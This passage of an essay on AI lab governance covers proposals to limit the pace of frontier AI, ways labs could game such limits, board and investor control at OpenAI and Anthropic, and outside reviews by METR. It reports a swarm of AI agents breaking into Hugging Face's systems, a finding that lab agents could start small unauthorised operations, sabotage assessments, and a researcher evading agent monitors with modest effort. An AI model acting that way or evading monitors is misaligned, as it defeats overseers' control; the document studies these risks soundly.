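The model assumes a single winner, a level of skill that never changes, and a disaster that depends only on the winner's precautions. Real labs all sell products, learn from each other, and can cause harm without being in the lead. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the reasoning about narrow leads applies to labs that are only months apart.

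It also bears on OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining scores. Microsoft and Anthropic released their figures within about two weeks, so all three companies now have a better idea of who is ahead. In the model, teams cannot make agreements, so they can use that knowledge only to adjust how hard they race. In the game with inspectors, the same knowledge helps catch cheats. Publishing measures of progress is therefore most useful alongside an agreed limit, and without one it may make the race worse. Labs could reduce this risk by publishing more about their safeguards than about how strong their models are.

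### Promises that depend on other labs

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Not For Private Gain's *AN OPEN LETTER*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under non-profit control, quotes Brockman expressing the same idea, that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

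In the racing model this clause would work well, because two teams that join forces no longer have a lead to defend. In practice, OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, how close that rival is, and what helping would involve. There is no public sign that it has treated Anthropic or Google as a rival that qualifies. Its recent position also fits poorly with the clause, because Altman and Brockman say in their November essay that they want many companies to succeed in a competitive market, whereas the Charter describes one project that OpenAI would join.

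The idea of a shared limit on the pace of AI development is also several years old. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that labs could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. It also proposed that an international body, like the one that inspects nuclear sites, check the largest projects. OpenAI wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects from such rules. Its earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* had rejected a permanent halt as neither possible nor desirable.

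Anthropic offered in June 2026 to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so too. That month, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI be regulated roughly as the United States regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. They would look for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The proposal would control individual models but not how fast the field advances, and Amodei thought it was too early for anything stricter.

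Three months later he changed his mind. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier lab, setting joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching agreements with China.

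The essay also described how a joint limit might work through a system of checkpoints. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, once a model reached a defined level of ability, the lab would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. For international agreements, Amodei set out four steps that he thinks would be increasingly hard to achieve. Countries would first ban uses such as developing biological weapons, then require safety tests before releases, then limit how far AI can improve itself, and finally restrict the overall pace of AI development.

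*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. They did not all support the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not stop a lab from using its strongest model internally to build the next one.

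On 29 September, President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The accord does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not enforceable in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

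### Comparing the proposals

Lab leaders made three more proposals in November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits on development, based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs would not pass the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wants labs to agree on how to test the next generation of models, and to attack one another's safety arguments, before anyone uses those models.

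On 30 November Amodei published five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them as risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further. During the waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, a lab could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

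In an essay published the same day, Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each successive level of ability.

| Proposal | What it limits | Measure | Who checks | What ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI's competition with a project close to success | A rival's estimated chance of success | OpenAI | Not stated |
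| Amodei's checkpoints | Further development or release of a model | Levels of ability and tests of safety | Outside evaluators | Evidence that the model has the required safety properties |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Days since the model became available | A government agency and embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it |
| Pachocki's common limits | Development beyond a set level | Perplexity and other measurements | Not stated | A concrete advance in monitoring |
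| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits | How far AI exceeds people | Perplexity and other evaluations | Not stated | More confidence in safety, or greater human abilities |
| White House Accord | Nothing about pace | No common measure | Each company's own staff, board committee and outside auditor | Does not apply |

The waiting period is the easiest of these to check, because evaluators only need to know when a lab finished a model and what it used the model for. But the period can end before researchers have solved anything. Pachocki's limit would last until they had found a solution, which could take years, and labs would have to agree beforehand on what counts as one.

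Häggström calculates how little time a short wait would add if AI needed six more generations to escape human control. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would add 84 days, and the wait that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures assume that each generation waits for the previous one and that labs make no other progress in the meantime.

Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei by proposing to limit even a perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Better safety research might never remove this reason for a limit. They leave it to society to decide how large the gap between AI and human understanding should be, but don't say how society would decide or who would enforce the decision. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level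 idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### Gaming the limit

When a limit depends on a measure, labs have a reason to improve their models in ways the measure misses. If labs agreed not to train a base model with a loss below 0.70, a lab could stop at 0.71 and spend the rest of its compute on reinforcement learning, whose gains perplexity does not capture. Both OpenAI proposals therefore combine perplexity with other tests, although neither specifies which ones.

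A waiting period has a similar weakness. If it applies only to a model that scores at least five points higher on some index than the last one, a lab could gain 20 points without waiting by building five models in a row, each four points stronger than the one before. An agency could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait.

Amodei wrote in September that limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier to get around than tests of a model's behaviour, according to NDTV Profit. By November he had made such a limit one of his main proposals. He relies on embedded evaluators to check that labs comply.

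Companies can game risk reports too. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could define the reports tightly enough to stop a determined company from complying only on paper. He notes that Anthropic already keeps a framework for complying with California law separate from its own safety policy. He still supports mandatory reports, but wants to know what would happen to a company that wrote a poor one.

A limit may also let progress build up until it ends. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, more computing power and better methods together multiply a lab's effective compute by nine. If labs stopped large training runs for six months but kept buying chips and improving their methods, the first run afterwards could use about three times as much effective compute as the last one before the stop. Safety researchers would gain six months, but the next model would be a larger step.

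### Who would gain

Critics on the left and the right suspect the labs of writing rules that suit themselves. The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company in the lead decide the pace. He notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's September essay appeared as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that testing and reporting rules would crush new companies that cannot afford them, and might also hurt open-source competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a similar complaint in a Freedom Bunker article and adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI.

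A rule's effect on competition depends on the kind of rule. A large fixed cost, such as a mandatory audit, is harder on a small company. A waiting period that covers only the most capable models holds back the leaders while others catch up. Anthropic would lose some of its lead under its own proposal.

A limit on how capable models may become is more suspect, because it would let the leading labs cut their spending together. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026, largely because it would lose customers if a rival built something better. If every lab agreed to halve this spending, Anthropic alone would save about $3 billion in six months, and no lab would fall behind the others. The agreement might still make AI safer, but the labs would have a financial reason to want it even if it didn't.

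Competition law exists partly to prevent such arrangements. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that regulators or private plaintiffs could treat an agreement to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Such an agreement could break the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

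Amodei has asked for a waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one. The waiver matters most while there is no legislation, because companies would not have to agree on a limit among themselves if Congress set the same one for every lab.

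### Labs and governments that do not join

A common limit is less effective when some developers don't adopt it. Microsoft, which trains its own large models, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. The accord also lets each company choose how to test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things.

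A bigger gap is that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If his waiting period added 12 to 18 months over six generations of models, it could erase that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft of model weights, to keep the lead from shrinking. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is further ahead than Amodei suggests, particularly in its ability to advance the frontier, and so can be more cautious.

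Slowing down at home while restricting China makes an agreement with China harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. The two governments have taken a first step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised the White House for setting up.

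President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. When he signed the accord two weeks later, he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In the two-lab game, this belief makes racing most attractive because it implies that the loser gets nothing.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has opposed Amodei's outlook for longer. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that companies make a technology safe by developing it in the open. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it would not give them more time to fix them. A slowdown might also leave chips unsold, most of them Nvidia's. Huang could sign the White House accord without changing his position, because it does not include a slowdown.

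Other opponents think the labs' proposals are far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, because Amodei's usual objection, that authoritarian states might develop the technology first, would then no longer apply.

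Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Amodei wants any federal law to let states pass stricter ones and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Trump could veto a speed limit on AI development, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

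## Who decides, and what outsiders can check

Until a law sets a common limit, each lab decides what to train and release. Executives make most of these decisions, and the labs differ mainly in who could overrule them.

### Formal power at the three labs

At OpenAI, company leaders decide whether to release a model after hearing from the internal Safety Advisory Group. In April 2025 OpenAI put all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve rotating one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The group's members are employees, so they advise the people they work for. The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, one condition was that this committee could halt a release even if the company's own rules permitted it.

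Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no separate board or trust. Demis Hassabis and his research heads answer to Google's chief executive and, above him, to the board of Alphabet, the parent company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes. The lab's safety framework doesn't specify who makes up its "governance function", so outsiders know less about who could stop a model there than at the other two labs.

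Anthropic has explained its structure in the most detail because it had to describe that structure to investors. Two special shares carry most of the power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold the other through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

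Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four people can direct it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder also owns ordinary shares, which Financial Express puts at 1.6% of the total vote after the stock market listing. Including that share, the founders together control about 61% of the vote. Several founders also run the work that other shareholders might want to question. Dario Amodei is chief executive, Jared Kaplan heads science, Tom Brown heads compute, and Sam McCandlish oversees the safety policy. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

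The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to choose directors willing to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Its power over the board is also limited. After a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes on his blog thezvi that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes only on special matters.

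Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust seems well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so on technical questions they depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers tell them.

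### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, using its greatest formal power. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, which was meant to let them put safety first. Altman returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Many were ready to follow him to Microsoft. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, left the board.

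The board told the public little more than that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Reporters later learned that directors believed he had misled them, most notably by making one of them think that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI director and chief scientist, gave more detail in October 2025 in sworn testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and he acknowledged that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

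This testimony is about Altman's honesty and management, not a decision to train or release a particular model. Honesty still matters for safety, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe. But the memo gave only one side's case, and some of it was second-hand. An investigation that OpenAI commissioned found in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

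The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor. It also gave staff little reason to take its side. Any lab's board would face the same problem, since a frontier lab is worth little without its researchers.

Brian Israel, then Anthropic's top lawyer, assured worried clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. The structure Anthropic has since adopted makes a repeat less likely, but partly because it favours the side that won at OpenAI. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, founders and employees could outvote the Trust without having to threaten to leave.

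### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue over its contents. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. Risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One listed risk is that AI might speed up research until models advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard" them.

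Anthropic is also more direct with investors about the financial downsides of safety work. It warns them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, as Tech Trenches reports. In an earlier draft, it said that new models drive customers' use of its services, and therefore its income. It also called safety work resource-intensive, with an uncertain return, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Together, these passages suggest that Anthropic loses sales when safety work delays a new model. The founders' voting control is meant to let the company accept such losses. In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with" their financial interests even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI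 lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that Amodei's September call for companies to improve their models more slowly "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by Mowshowitz on thezvi. Anthropic had said something similar when it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, explaining that it was mainly worried about future models that could fully automate AI research. The essay and the prospectus are compatible if the essay was a proposal for the whole industry. But many readers could have taken it as a description of Anthropic's own plans, and an investor who did so might have expected fewer releases and less revenue.

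Securities law gives a company strong reasons to be accurate in a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document contains an important false statement or omits important information it should have included, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's pretraining delay than Amodei's essay is.

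General warnings are less informative. In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, points out that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for fraud if a disaster occurs. A company therefore has a reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, and readers can't tell which ones its managers expect.

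The same law can discourage a company from publishing more than it must. If Anthropic releases an important figure soon after selling shares, investors may ask why it was not in the prospectus, and they can challenge every choice made in calculating it. Companies also limit what they say in public during a "quiet period" around a listing, and Anthropic's runs until 14 December. Mowshowitz therefore expected that Anthropic would probably not publish its pretraining losses before then.

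Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in early December, so the quiet-period rules were less of an obstacle than Mowshowitz feared. Anthropic has also applied them selectively. In late October it cited the quiet period when it declined to answer questions from the Los Angeles Times, but about a week later McCandlish posted a long public statement about the company's research. The rules mainly concern statements that might promote the shares, so a lawyer could defend treating the two cases differently. Still, when a newly listed lab cites the rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is unable to answer or prefers not to.

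OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with its essays. Altman said in September that the company no longer planned to go public in 2026, because doing so would be ill-advised with "everything happening with safety".

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Employees often know more than directors or investors about what a lab is doing. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can act on that knowledge. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment.

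OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. It has not publicly identified the information or explained what else it accuses them of.

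Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that labs are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

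On 8 October the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, to support open discussion between its researchers and other safety experts, and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would say this whether or not it was true. Clear written rules would be better evidence that the company agrees.

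Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have a serious case that it can't publish for legal reasons, and the researchers can't answer an accusation whose details they say they don't know. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, which suggests that the company tolerated public criticism. METR also published a critical test of OpenAI's monitoring systems later in October, so the dismissals didn't immediately end cooperation between METR and OpenAI.

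Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, the lack of an explanation could make its remaining staff more cautious. An employee who helps an outside reviewer has to decide what to share, and will probably share less if the limits are unclear. Reviewers might then see only the documents they already know to ask for.

The case also shows how much staff influence depends on numbers. In 2023, 95% of OpenAI's staff backed Altman, and together they reversed a decision by the board. By comparison, Wang estimated that the roughly 1,400 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development were 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Individuals can also resign in protest, as Jan Leike did in May 2024, saying that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A resignation draws public attention to a problem, but the lab loses an internal critic.

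### What each kind of outside check can establish

Labs have let outsiders examine their work in several ways. They differ mainly in what the reviewers see and who can verify their conclusions.

| Check | What reviewers see | What they can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | One model, for days or weeks | Abilities and faults that appear in the tests | How the lab uses the model, or what its stronger models can do |
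| Reviewing a risk report | The lab's argument, often with private evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the lab left out evidence against it |
| Deep access with redactions | Internal data and interviews on a chosen question | An independent answer to that question | A result that the public can check |
| Embedded evaluators | Daily work and internal systems | Whether the lab follows its own rules | Whether those rules are strict enough |

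Tests of a finished model usually come just before release, by which time the lab may have been using the model internally for months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic reviews of a whole company are a much more promising way to assess the risk from misaligned AI. For its first review of this kind, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small operation without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing one released model, because the risk depends on the strongest internal models and on how closely each company watches them.

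A review of a risk report can expose weak reasoning. METR (2026) accepted the low risk rating in Anthropic's February report but not the argument for it. Reviewers can also check a lab's redactions. Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted text of a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and METR reviewed the redactions as well as the argument. But the lab still writes the report and chooses much of the evidence. After a pilot review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game them.

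Deep access lets reviewers start from their own question. In its 11-week study of Anthropic, METR asked how fast the company was progressing and why, then requested the data it needed. According to Zvi, it got most of what it wanted. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive, and the two sides agreed in advance to exclude some topics from the interviews. METR also relied on two of Anthropic's own researchers, who probably knew more about the subject than anyone else, to collect data and help with the analysis.

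Evaluators inside a company can check what it does as well as what it writes. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A written description of the system might not have revealed this weakness. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

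A permanent evaluator could check a promise such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. If 2% of the jobs run on the model during the wait broke the rule, an evaluator who examined 150 jobs at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But no sample, however large, would find violations on a cluster whose records the evaluator can't see, so complete access matters more than sample size.

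None of these arrangements gives outsiders the power to stop a model. They are also voluntary, so a lab can end them or offer less access next time, though this would somewhat hurt its reputation.

### The dispute over redaction

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but not to hide that it had done so. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the removed information.

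McCandlish defended the redactions on both safety and commercial grounds. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He acknowledged a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it. He also argued that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture, and that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

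When METR released the report, it warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal". Brinsa complains that readers got the verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. He wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi, suspects that the unredacted report contains Anthropic's pretraining losses. He argues that such numbers can't be very sensitive, because OpenAI published its own. Anthropic released a loss curve a month after METR's report, which supports his argument, but no outsider has confirmed that the losses were among the redactions.

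Calvin's objection does not answer McCandlish's main argument. A loss curve shows how fast a lab is improving, while a description of its training methods could help a rival catch up. Anthropic therefore has a better case for hiding its methods than its measurements. Methods and measurements are sometimes hard to separate, though. Rivals who saw a chart of which stage of training improved most would know where to look for improvements of their own.

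A government agency or a second evaluator could also read the full report in confidence and say whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. The public would still have to trust somebody, but it would no longer depend on a single organisation that needs the labs' permission to do its work. METR has so far been willing to criticise a company that gave it access, as it did over Anthropic's August risk report.
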